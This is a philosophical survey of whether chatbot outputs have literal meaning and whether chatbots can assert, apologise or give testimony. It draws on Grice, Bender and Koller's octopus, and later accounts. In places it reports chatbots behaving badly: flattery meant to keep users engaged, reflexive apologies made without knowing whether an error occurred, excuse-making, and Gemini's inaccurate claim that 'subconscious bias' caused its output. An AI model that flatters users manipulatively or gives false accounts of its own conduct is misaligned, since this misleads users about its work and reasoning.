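Vlaad asked whether a machine-written novella means something beyond the literal meaning of its sentences, and she took the literal meaning for granted. Some philosophers of language think that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning at all and only resembles English, as the wave poem did if nobody wrote it. If they are right, no chatbot has ever given a true or false answer.

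An ambiguous word helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose a woman sees something brown wedged in her attic window, describes it to a chatbot, and asks what kind of wildlife it could be. The chatbot outputs "A bat is stuck in the window." She then finds that the object is her son's baseball bat. Most people would say the chatbot was wrong, because she had asked about animals. Her son says the output was true, because a bat is stuck in the window. Anyone who disagrees with him has to explain what made "bat" mean the animal in that output.

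### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

The dispute goes back to *Meaning*, a short paper by the Oxford philosopher Paul Grice (1957), which distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles, and three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural, and he explained nonnatural meaning in terms of what people intend.

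Grice reached his analysis by adding conditions until it fitted his examples. Someone might leave another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective suspect its owner. That person intends to produce a belief but hasn't told the detective anything. So Grice also required that the person intend the audience to recognize this intention. Herod met that condition when he presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, since he wanted her to believe that John was dead and to see that he wanted this. But the head was proof enough by itself, so Grice did not think Herod had meant, by showing it, that John was dead.

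Grice then compared a photograph with a drawing. If a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X in a compromising situation, Mr X will be suspicious whatever the man intended, and would have been if he had come across it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, Mr X has reason for suspicion only if he takes the drawing as an attempt to tell him something, and not as a doodle. Grice thought that only the man with the drawing meant something by it. The resulting analysis spells out what a communicative intention requires. A speaker means that something is so by an utterance if the speaker intends:

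1. that the audience believe it;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that the audience's recognition be part of its reason for believing it.

Grice and others went on revising these clauses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes a counterexample by the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which Alice sings in a raucous voice to drive Bob out of the room. She wants him to leave partly because he sees that she wants him gone, but she hides from him that she wants this to be his reason. Alice satisfies all three clauses without telling Bob to go, so Schiffer required that the relevant intentions be common knowledge between speaker and audience. In 1968, Grice decided that someone who makes a statement need only intend the audience to think the speaker believes it.

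Grice hoped to explain sentence meaning in the same terms. The British Academy's *Paul Grice*, a memoir, calls this a "heroic two-stage attempt", first to explain what a person means on one occasion through that person's intentions, and then to build linguistic meaning on top of that. In 1957 he suggested only that a sentence means roughly what people intend to get across with it. Since most possible sentences have never been uttered, he proposed in 1968 that speakers have procedures for using individual words and ways of combining them. A sentence then has a certain meaning in a group if the group's members have the procedure of uttering it to get that meaning across. The encyclopedia notes that this does not fully reduce meaning to intention, because Grice had to assume that words already have interpretations.

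On this account, the English sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" has two meanings because of how English speakers use it, whether or not chatbots exist. The dispute is about whether the string on the woman's screen was a use of that sentence, and with which meaning. Neale stresses in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language* that Grice distinguished what someone says with a sentence on an occasion from both sentence meaning and speaker meaning. A neighbour who shouted the sentence across the fence would have said that an animal was stuck, whatever else he meant by it. The woman's son is asking what, if anything, the chatbot's output said.

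Grice observed that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump, and he treated such context as evidence of what the speaker intends. The question about wildlife is equally good evidence that "bat" means the animal, but only if there was an intention behind the word. Grice was also inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, though he found it unnatural to say that somebody had meant this by the change. He still thought that somebody's intentions were involved, presumably those of the people who decided what red would signal, whereas nobody decided what the chatbot would tell this woman.

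Stone and Stojnić state the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot outputs are meaningful, they can be meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Each account below rejects or weakens at least one of them.

### The octopus and the parrots

Bender and Koller's (2020) *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) made the most influential early argument against meaning in language models. They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic forms, such as marks on a page, and the communicative intents that people use those forms to evoke. They argued that a system trained only to predict forms could not learn this relation, because the training data doesn't contain the intents. It also could not learn the conventional meanings of words, they argued, since these too connect language to things outside it.

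Bender and Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, and then cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and can only reply "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

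They concluded that the octopus's replies made sense only because the islander made sense of them. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues extended the point to all readers of generated text, in the paper that popularized "stochastic parrots" as a name for language models. They described the reader's sense of understanding as "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language", a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote.

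Bender and Koller applied their argument only to systems trained on form alone. They listed kinds of data that would take a system beyond form, including photographs paired with text, records of whether a dialogue succeeded, and unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Developers have since provided all three. They train models on captioned images, let them run the code they write and reward them when it passes the tests, and reward them for completing users' tasks. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that human ratings also connect a model's words to the world, because the raters hold those words to a standard of truth. Today's leading chatbots give sensible answers about bears and catapults. The octopus argument doesn't apply directly to these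 chatbots, whatever it showed about GPT-2.

None of this training guarantees communicative intent. A model that has learned from captioned photographs which animals people call bats connects the word to the animals, but it might still not intend the woman in the garden to believe anything. Bender later emphasises this point more in *Meaning making with artificial agents* (2024), slides for a talk that compare several machines. A "No parking" sign has no intent of its own and represents the intent of the people who put it up. A calculator probably represents its makers' intent to give correct answers. A program that books flights has a limited aim, tied to its database, of finding out where the traveller wants to go. For a language model, Bender suggests that the aim is engagement "without commitment to content", and asks which person or organisation would want to be accountable for text that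 none of them controls.

### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that the outputs are meaningless

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for a more sweeping conclusion, that these outputs have no literal meaning. Their first premise is that a string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes. Their second is that language models don't have those attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe models as trained purely on text, which is out of date, but their main argument doesn't depend on it.

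Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with examples of human speakers. In one, Sita mistakes a baseball bat in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it really is, so they understand her to be talking about the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention made "bat" the word for the animal, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it otherwise. The chatbot's output resembles Sita's remark except that, on their view, nothing settles the meaning of "bat" as her intention did. It therefore said neither that an animal was in the window nor that a baseball bat was.

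Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers take "she" to be Maya, but readers who know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things will take it to be Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only a speaker's intention can settle whom "she" refers to, so if a model outputs these sentences, there is no fact about whom it refers to. They argue similarly that "tall" requires somebody to intend a particular comparison, since a five-year-old of 130 centimetres is tall for his age but short for a human being.

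Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every sentence needs an intention behind it, even if it is not ambiguous. Like Michaels in his discussion of the marks in the sand, they start from the point that the same shapes could mean something else in another code. Conventions give the shapes a meaning, but they vary between communities. People can communicate only if they settle on the same interpretation, so something must determine which conventions govern a particular use, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it is the speaker's intention. In their example, Sita says, "There is something in the boot." A boot is footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it can also be the luggage space of a car, so her intention has to determine which variety she is speaking. On their view, even a sentence with only one meaning in English depends on somebody using it as English.

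Hattiangadi and Schoubye admit that intention has limits. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when she is speaking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. Their opponents could reply that the place and the audience may sometimes rule out every meaning but one, leaving nothing for an intention to decide. The wildlife question seems to do this for "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that the setting only narrows what a speaker could reasonably intend, so without a speaker there is nothing to narrow.

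Few people think about conventions when they talk, and small children speak without having the concept of a convention, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing her animal concept causes her to speak, that causal link is her implicit intention to talk about the animal.

They give several reasons why models lack even this much. Before a model processes text, software splits it into chunks called tokens, which often don't match words, and gives each kind of token a number. The model then represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the writer meant the animal or the club. The same type of network can also process images or protein sequences, and nothing in its calculations marks the data as language. Training also rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs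 it has would be about which tokens go together.

Stone and Stojnić's account of the network shows that the claim about vectors holds only for the first stage of processing. The point about other kinds of data is weak, since nerve cells pass on much the same electrical signals whether these began in the eye or the ear. The argument from training is stronger, but it assumes that a system trained to predict text can represent only patterns in text. Whether that is true is partly a question for experiments on what models represent.

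Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from strings that, on their view, mean nothing. They imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." Someone who saw it would read it automatically, taking "bat" to mean the animal or the piece of equipment, whichever came to mind. In effect, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, and they think that chatbot users do the same. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the output is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", it makes sense to read "bat" as the animal, because that reading answers the question and is more likely to teach the user something.

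This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the interpretation so often turns out to be true. Someone who read ant trails as English would learn nothing about mammals except by luck. Readers who treat chatbot outputs as English often learn true things about mammals, so the outputs, read as English, must have some systematic connection with the facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say this connection is merely statistical, but their opponents think a connection of the right kind is enough for meaning.

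### Words that keep their meaning because of their history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, also start with ants, whose trail happens to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." They compare it with a text message containing the same sentence from Luke, a logic student who read the claim in a bad article and knows nothing else about Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's message therefore makes a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, even though the one thing Luke believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. This means that Luke's knowledge can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that the connection runs through the history of the name, from Luke to the article and back through earlier users to Peano. People also defer to experts, so someone who can't tell a beech from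 an elm still refers to beeches with the word "beech". Externalism is the view that such facts outside the speaker's mind fix what words refer to.

A model trained on the same article receives a name with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and they leave it open. Membership may require an intention to use words as the community does, but perhaps only a simple, implicit one, which children have without being able to describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen for exchanging messages. If Izzy writes about Peano, most people would accept that he refers to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy has a mind, so his case doesn't show that something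 without one could refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it removes the need for intentions. They quote Kripke's condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

History alone also doesn't settle the quarrel between the woman and her son, because "bat" is two words with two histories, and a model's training data is full of both. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a rule that might choose between them. They argue that what a system's word denotes depends on the main causal source of the information that came with the word in training, and that the system needs no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one starting vector for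 "Muhammad", a name millions of people share. If a famous boxer is the main source, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. By the same reasoning, if sports reports outnumbered nature writing in the training data, every "bat" in the chatbot's output would mean sporting equipment, and the son would be right.

### Models as libraries

Lederman and Mahowald explain more precisely how history could matter. They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. Libraries have no intentions, but their books are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald say an author's own inscriptions have basic meaning and copies have derivative meaning. If a page about Shakespeare falls out of a book and into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare.

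Chatbots mostly produce sentences that are not copies, so Lederman and Mahowald have to show that a new sentence can inherit a meaning. A program that copies single words at random from a body of text might by chance produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564." They think each word would be meaningful but the sentence would not, because nothing in the source text caused the words to fit together. Next they imagine a program that replaces the names in a human sentence with other names. If it turned the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the new sentence would be false but meaningful, since the program reliably preserves the grammar of its input. Their rough test for this kind of dependence is whether the outputs would have a feature if the source text had it, and would lack it if the source text did not.

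Lederman and Mahowald did not design the test for ambiguous words, but it helps with "bat". If English speakers had always called the animal a flittermouse, a model trained on their writing would have answered the question about wildlife with "A flittermouse is stuck in the window." If they had instead always had a different name for the sporting equipment, the answer would still have been "A bat is stuck in the window." The output therefore depended on people's use of "bat" for the animal, so the son is wrong. This version of the test also avoids the problem of the famous boxer, because it doesn't matter which word is more common in the training data.

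Hattiangadi and Schoubye have two objections to accounts of this type. The first is that effects don't in general represent their causes, so a causal route from animals to the output isn't enough for the output to be about animals. The second applies Lederman and Mahowald's own test to English*, an imagined language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the training text had the same statistical patterns, a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that outputs depend on word patterns and not on whether anyone could understand them. But speakers of English* could understand those outputs in English*, just as English speakers understand them in English. In both cases the outputs are intelligible in the language of the people who wrote the training text, which is what derivative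 meaning requires. The first objection is harder to answer, though defenders can say that the causes in this case are themselves meaningful uses of words, as they are with a photocopy.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for the library view. In one test, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent a new name for a real historical figure and describe that person. It produced "Marion Starlight" and facts that fit Robespierre. The name can't have inherited its reference from the training data, because nobody had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, for anyone who gives some credence to the view that a system has these states if they explain its behaviour well. Stone and Stojnić reply that a friend playing the same game might try to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but get the facts wrong and produce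 the same description. The text would still be about Robespierre, they say, so the name's reference doesn't depend on what its inventor intended.

### Stone and Stojnić: the choice of a word without an intention

Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, whether the speaker is a person or a chatbot. Their best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "Rats belong to the family felidae." In a trivia contest the slip would lose points, because the sentence is false. The word "rats" had its ordinary meaning even though the speaker did not intend to use it.

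Stone and Stojnić draw on psychologists' models of speech to explain slips such as saying "cat" for "dog". In these models, a concept in the speaker's mind activates an entry in a mental dictionary, and some of the activation spreads to related entries. The most active entry then controls what the speaker says. They hold that this entry also determines which word the speaker has used, and that the word's meaning comes from its history, through the people from whom the speaker learned it.

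They argue that a language model also distinguishes homonyms when it selects words. The network starts with one vector for "racket" and adjusts it according to the surrounding words, using a mechanism called attention. Training moves the versions near "tennis" and "serve" one way and the versions near "din" and "banging" another, because this improves the model's predictions. After a question about wildlife, the processing of "bat" should therefore follow the animal pattern, so the woman can tell her son that the output contained the animal word. In principle, researchers could check this by looking at the network's activity.

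The evidence they cite for word senses comes from 2019 and 2021 studies of BERT, an older Google model that fills in gaps in text and doesn't hold conversations. These studies are better evidence that networks distinguish senses in text they process than that networks select one sense when they produce a word. Models usually have a single output token for both kinds of bat, so the difference must lie in the activity that made that token likely. After a question about wildlife, that activity probably matches one sense. This is less clear for a bare "bat" in a surreal poem, where the activity might match both senses at once.

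Stone and Stojnić also reject the argument from pronouns. They think that rules of language connect a pronoun to whichever suitable person is most prominent at that point in the text. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" is Stanley if the sentence reports two similar attacks, and Phil if it reports Liz's response to Phil. To show that readers follow a rule and don't just guess at intentions, they use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find the sentence wrong and take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make sense. If they were looking for the most plausible intention, they would choose Thatcher.

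This works well once the connection between two sentences is clear. But the sentence about Phil has two possible connections, and something has to determine which one a particular output has. Stone and Stojnić could say that the way the output is produced determines the connection, as it determines the word. They offer evidence from networks for words, but not for connections, so their reply to the red glasses example is less complete than their reply to "bat".

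Someone who thinks meaning depends on intentions can also accept the example of the rats. The speaker who made that slip was still trying to speak English to other people and to say something true. The slip shows that a word can have its meaning without a matching intention, but not that words could have meanings if the speaker had no intentions at all. To cover that case, Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots with chess programs. A chess program's output counts as a move because the program acts in accordance with the rules, although it isn't trying to follow them. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether language is like chess in this respect.

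Cappelen and Dever now take the opposite approach from Stone and Stojnić. In a 2025 book, *Going Whole Hog*, they claim that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions and uses language meaningfully, as people do. On this view, the chatbot itself told the woman there was an animal in her window. Stone and Stojnić reply that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system.

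### Which accounts allow an output to be false

When people call an output an error or a "hallucination", they imply that it means something, since a meaningless string can't be false. This point is central to Stone and Stojnić's case. They argue that critics of chatbots need outputs to be meaningful, because otherwise a fabricated quotation couldn't be false.

Treating a chatbot as an instrument and its outputs as natural signs, the way spots are signs of measles, would not help these critics. By Grice's test, if a patient has the spots but not measles, the spots did not mean measles, so they were not false. Likewise, the woman could complain that the output was a poor sign of what was in her window, but not that it was untrue.

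Hattiangadi and Schoubye can keep much of the ordinary complaint, because they describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. A company could measure a chatbot's accuracy this way without deciding whether its outputs really have meanings. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye cannot tell the son that he has misunderstood. They say that reading "bat" as sporting equipment in the answer about flying mammals would not strictly be a misunderstanding, only a poor choice for someone who wants to learn something. The equipment reading makes that answer false, but in the attic window case it makes the output true, so a company that wanted a better accuracy score could take the son's side whenever an ambiguity allowed it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist on the most natural interpretation, but then naturalness serves the same purpose that meaning does for other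 philosophers.

The other accounts allow the output to be false, but under different conditions. Mandelkern and Linzen can call it false if the model belongs to the community of English speakers and something besides the word's history picks out the animal. Lederman and Mahowald can treat it like "Barack Obama was born in 1564", as long as derivative meaning extends from the name-swapping program to a modern chatbot. Stone and Stojnić count it as false if the network selected the animal word. Their condition is the easiest to check, because it concerns how the output was produced and doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind.

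Stone and Stojnić discuss a chatbot that called a writer's essay "stunning". They would not accept this as true, because the word normally expresses the speaker's own taste and they don't think the chatbot has any. By the same reasoning, the chatbot that told the bereaved woman "I am so sorry" used an ordinary English sentence, which is false if "I" refers to a chatbot that feels nothing. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the sentence is neither true nor false, and she can object only to what it led her to believe. Stone and Stojnić add that such language can be unacceptable even when it is true. Flattery that keeps a user talking would be manipulative, they argue, even if the chatbot had real taste and admired the essay.

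## Arguments about sincerity: can a chatbot assert, apologise or lie?

A sentence can have its ordinary meaning without anyone vouching for it. Someone who tests a microphone by saying "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" uses a meaningful, true sentence but hasn't told anybody anything about Chad. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) uses this example to separate meaningful speech from assertion, which is putting a claim forward as true and being answerable for it. So Stone and Stojnić could be right that a chatbot's sentences are true or false even if nobody has told the bereaved woman that her father was proud of her.

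### What it takes to assert something

Some philosophers tie assertion to the speaker's state of mind. A few early accounts required speakers to believe what they assert, which would make it impossible to assert a lie. A weaker version requires only that speakers be able to believe or disbelieve the claim and intend to convey it. Other philosophers tie assertion to the responsibilities speakers take on. Listeners expect people who make a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why they think it is true, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported.

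The friend in case A satisfies both accounts. If the woman texts back "When did he say that?", her friend owes her an answer, and if he has none, he should take the sentence back.

The accounts conflict over case B if the friend pasted the chatbot's note without reading it. He wasn't thinking about the father's pride, so he can't have intended her to believe in it. But he sent the note in his own name, and not having read it doesn't excuse him from answering her question. If asserting a sentence means being answerable for it, he asserted this one, much as people who sign contracts without reading them take on the terms.

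In case C, the woman can ask the chatbot the same question. It may offer reasons, or it may withdraw the sentence and point out that it never knew her father. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot that responds in these ways has asserted anything.

### The dispute over chatbots

Williams and Bayne count this behaviour as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously, since thermometers and recorded messages can't defend or withdraw anything. They add that chatbots produce many kinds of speech, including questions, warnings and stories. When researchers complain that a model hallucinates, they mean that it presents a falsehood as fact, not that it includes falsehoods in a short story the user asked for. They therefore assume that some outputs do present things as facts. Williams and Bayne also note that people keep using chatbots because their outputs are informative often enough, so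 informing people is arguably part of what the outputs are for.

The most familiar objection is that models lack the required states of mind. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that a machine's "assertions" need scare quotes, because the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not reflect what one believes. Grice's analysis leads to a similar objection. If asserting requires intending that listeners recognise one's intention, a system that doesn't keep track of other minds can't assert anything.

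Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller reply with an example. Suppose an employee reads out a gate change over an airport loudspeaker, and the next day a computer plays the same announcement. The computer's announcement has the same function and sounds the same to travellers, who learn the gate from it for the same reason. If the employee made an assertion, Freiman and Miller ask, why didn't the computer? Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks this reply shows that arguments from the concept of assertion achieve little by themselves. A defender of chatbots can give up the word "assertion" and call the outputs "quasi-assertions". Perhaps listeners gain knowledge whenever a reliable source of information causes the sentence, whatever the speaker believes or intends.

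The airport example supports less than it seems to, because the airport decided what kind of fact the computer would announce and connected the computer to the flight schedule. If someone disconnected it, the announcements would sound the same, but travellers would learn nothing from them except by luck. A chatbot that looks up the registry office's opening hours resembles the connected computer, while one that produces "Your father was proud of you" for a stranger resembles the disconnected one.

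Almotahari looks for a deeper difference in how people pass on knowledge. In a cooperative conversation, speakers consider what the listener wants to find out and try to get it right. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect, and argues that people who benefit from it owe respect in return, because otherwise they are "mooching". If chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them respect. Almotahari thinks users owe them none, and concludes that chatbots lack the attitude and so can't cooperate in this sense or give anyone their word.

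This argument depends heavily on the claim that users owe chatbots no respect, and people who are unsure of that claim could reverse the argument. Discursive respect is a disposition to weigh the other person's aim in deliberating about what to say, and to act accordingly. If a chatbot turned out to deliberate in the relevant sense, users might owe it respect after all.

Butlin and Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne set out, hold that listeners must be able to sanction an asserter. This requires that listeners track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do track how reliable chatbots are, and training on human ratings makes some models sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press after a wrong reading. After enough presses, the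 thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its own poor record, but it isn't making assertions and the button doesn't punish it, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so on their view chatbots also fail the third condition.

Williams and Bayne take a position between the two camps. Drawing on how assertion develops in children, they argue for a category of proto-assertion and apply it to chatbots as borderline cases. A toddler who says the dog has gone out may well be right, and a parent may go and look, but nobody holds the toddler responsible for the claim as they would an adult. The comparison explains why chatbots seem in some ways to assert things and in other ways not to, but toddlers come to care about being believed, and nobody knows whether chatbots will.

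### Who asserts "Your father was proud of you"?

If the chatbot doesn't assert a sentence, somebody else may. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks at the shop only as his proxy, so the request is his. On this view, a chatbot could speak as its developer's proxy, whether or not it understands or believes anything.

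Williams and Bayne object that a proxy normally acts for a clearly identifiable principal, as the daughter does. The funeral home that dictates its chatbot's condolences would be such a principal. It chose the claim, and it should answer for it. A general-purpose chatbot is different, because its developer chose no claim about this father. Its outputs also conflict with one another. On the same afternoon it might tell one user that a poem is brilliant and another that the same poem is dull. If the developer asserted everything by proxy, it would constantly contradict itself. It can still be at fault for releasing a system that invents comforting facts, in the way that a manufacturer can be at fault for a bad product without having asserted anything. (Who is legally responsible for outputs is a separate matter.)

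In case B, the best candidate is the user who sends the text. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT argues that people who publish a statement put their reputation behind it, and can't excuse it as chatbot output if it proves false. The friend should gain credit if the sentence is true and lose credit if it isn't, whatever software he used and even if he didn't read it.

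In case C, the person at the keyboard is the audience, so she can't be the one telling herself about her father. TsviBT's answer is that a language model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Mallory's fictionalism makes this answer easier to accept by explaining how people could learn from sentences that nobody asserted. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) illustrates the view with the constellation Orion. A friend who tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there is using a story about a Greek hunter to point out real stars, and neither of you has to believe in the hunter. In the same way, users can treat a chatbot's answer as if someone had claimed it and use it to learn about the world.

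According to Magnus and colleagues, people can pretend without noticing, as long as they would recognise the fiction if challenged. That seems right for a user who asks how to register a death, but less clear for the woman at night with her phone, who might be upset to discover that she had been pretending. Williams and Bayne reject both the proxy view and fictionalism.

For ordinary case C conversations, "nobody" is the most defensible answer on present evidence, though the model comes closest. That answer would be harder to defend if tests showed that models have beliefs they can choose to express or conceal. Even then, Butlin and Viebahn would ask whether the model faces any consequences for being wrong.

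### Apologies

"I am so sorry" in the note expresses sympathy, since the friend didn't cause the death, but the same words can be an apology. Suppose somebody told the woman the wrong time for the funeral and she missed it. In case A, the friend made the mistake and writes the apology himself. In case B, he made the mistake and has a chatbot write the apology. In case C, the chatbot gave her the wrong time, and it outputs an apology when she complains.

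Magnus and colleagues start with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the categorical apology, his term for the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features. Among other things, the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so, shares the moral principle that makes the act wrong, commits to not repeating it, and feels something like guilt or sorrow. A bank's recorded message apologising for the delay acknowledges a fact and reaches the caller, but has almost none of the other features. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology.

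The friend in case A can offer a categorical apology. In case B, he still has the standing to accept blame, and he can adopt the chatbot's words and mean them. But Smith's list also requires apologisers to do more than say what they have been told to say, and the woman can't tell from the text whether the friend did. In case C, the output may be longer and kinder than the bank's recording. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot in October 2024 that one of its answers had cost them $130, it replied that it was "really sorry" and understood their frustration. It then asked what the topic had been, so it had apologised without any information about whether it had made the mistake.

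Smith treats his list as an ideal, and many real apologies fall short of it. Magnus and colleagues therefore need further arguments to show that chatbots can't apologise at all. They argue that an apology is an act, more like an umpire's call than a report, and that it requires both the standing to perform it and first-person attitudes. Someone who hears "I am angry" understands that "I" refers to the speaker, whereas a model, they argue, uses "I" because its training text was full of it.

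That last argument is weaker than the others, because a chatbot can correctly track which participant did what. In one of their own examples, a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model gave a user a string of excuses for not providing links. It then correctly stated that it shouldn't have made its earlier claims about copyright and neutrality. But there was no person behind the output who would now behave differently because they had admitted this.

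Magnus and colleagues base their argument from moral agency on this absence. People who accept an apology treat the other party as having changed, and the apology repairs the relationship because both sides recognise this. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when the complaint is unfair. A person who did this would be trying to smooth things over, and few people would give the apology much weight. Even if the chatbot does better next time, they argue, this isn't because of a decision its apology expressed. They also mention that many chatbots keep no memory between conversations but acknowledge that some do, so this point depends on the product.

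Mallory thinks users pretend that chatbots make claims. Magnus and colleagues say that pretending a chatbot has apologised has no comparable use. Pretending that it has asserted something can lead the user to a fact about, for example, opening hours, but pretending that it has apologised leads only to more imaginary facts about the chatbot. They allow an exception for a better-designed chatbot that apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had been right, because its apologies would give the user information about what had gone wrong.

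Many critics dismiss chatbot output as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for statements made without caring whether they are true. Magnus and colleagues argue that this criticism misses what is wrong with chatbot apologies. In their view, an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate, so critics can't fault it for indifference to its own truth. The chatbot is also indifferent to whether the apology succeeds as an act, and they see this as the problem. They conclude that critics should either widen Frankfurt's term to cover this or find a new insult.

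Magnus and colleagues go slightly too far in separating apologies from truth, because most apologies contain claims. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, it blamed "a subconscious bias on my part". That is a claim about what caused its output, and it could be false. Frankfurt's criticism applies to that part of the apology, and their broader criticism applies to the rest, including any promise to do better.

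In case C, the woman may still be owed an apology, and the company that runs the chatbot is the one with the standing to give it. Magnus and colleagues warn designers that elaborate chatbot apologies can mislead users, and argue that users need to know who is responsible for a chatbot's failures.

### Believing something on a person's word

Testimony is telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. TsviBT denies that machine text is testimony because readers want access to the thinking that produced the words. A reader can ask a human writer what a term meant, which alternatives they rejected and how sure they are. Other people can keep a record of how often that writer is right on a given subject, and can trace a claim back to whoever first made it.

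One of TsviBT's examples shows why tracing matters. David decides to ostracise Alice because Carol told him she is a liar and Bob told him she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has one witness but thinks he has two. Chatbots can cause the same error on a large scale. If two relatives each send the bereaved woman a message about her father's pride, she will naturally take them for two witnesses, though the same software may have written both messages and perhaps neither relative heard him say anything.

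Some of TsviBT's complaints depend on what chatbots can do. Chatbots do answer follow-up questions, and many can now cite sources. But TsviBT also argues that even if models turned out to have minds, text a model wrote would not be the testimony of the person who posted it. In case B, the friend is answerable for the sentence, but it doesn't report anything he knows unless its content came from him.

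In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defended human writing on different grounds. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quotes his argument at length in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. Schwitzgebel grants that a good argument is good whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and can't check every detail, so they need "evidence about evidence", or signs that a text deserves their attention. In his view, expert authorship is such a sign, even if a model could have produced exactly the same text. He thinks an expert's approval of a model's draft is weaker evidence, because people reading a finished text tend to agree too easily and accept words that are only roughly right. He therefore wants journals to reject papers written by AI, though he doesn't oppose every use of language models in writing.

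Schwitzgebel's argument is about reliability, and it doesn't require readers to care about minds for their own sake. It assumes that human experts "think differently and better" than language models, a premise disputed by a reader commenting as Matt. If models became better than experts in some field, the same reasoning would make machine authorship the better sign of reliability. TsviBT's argument would still apply, because it concerns what a person is doing when they offer a text as their own.

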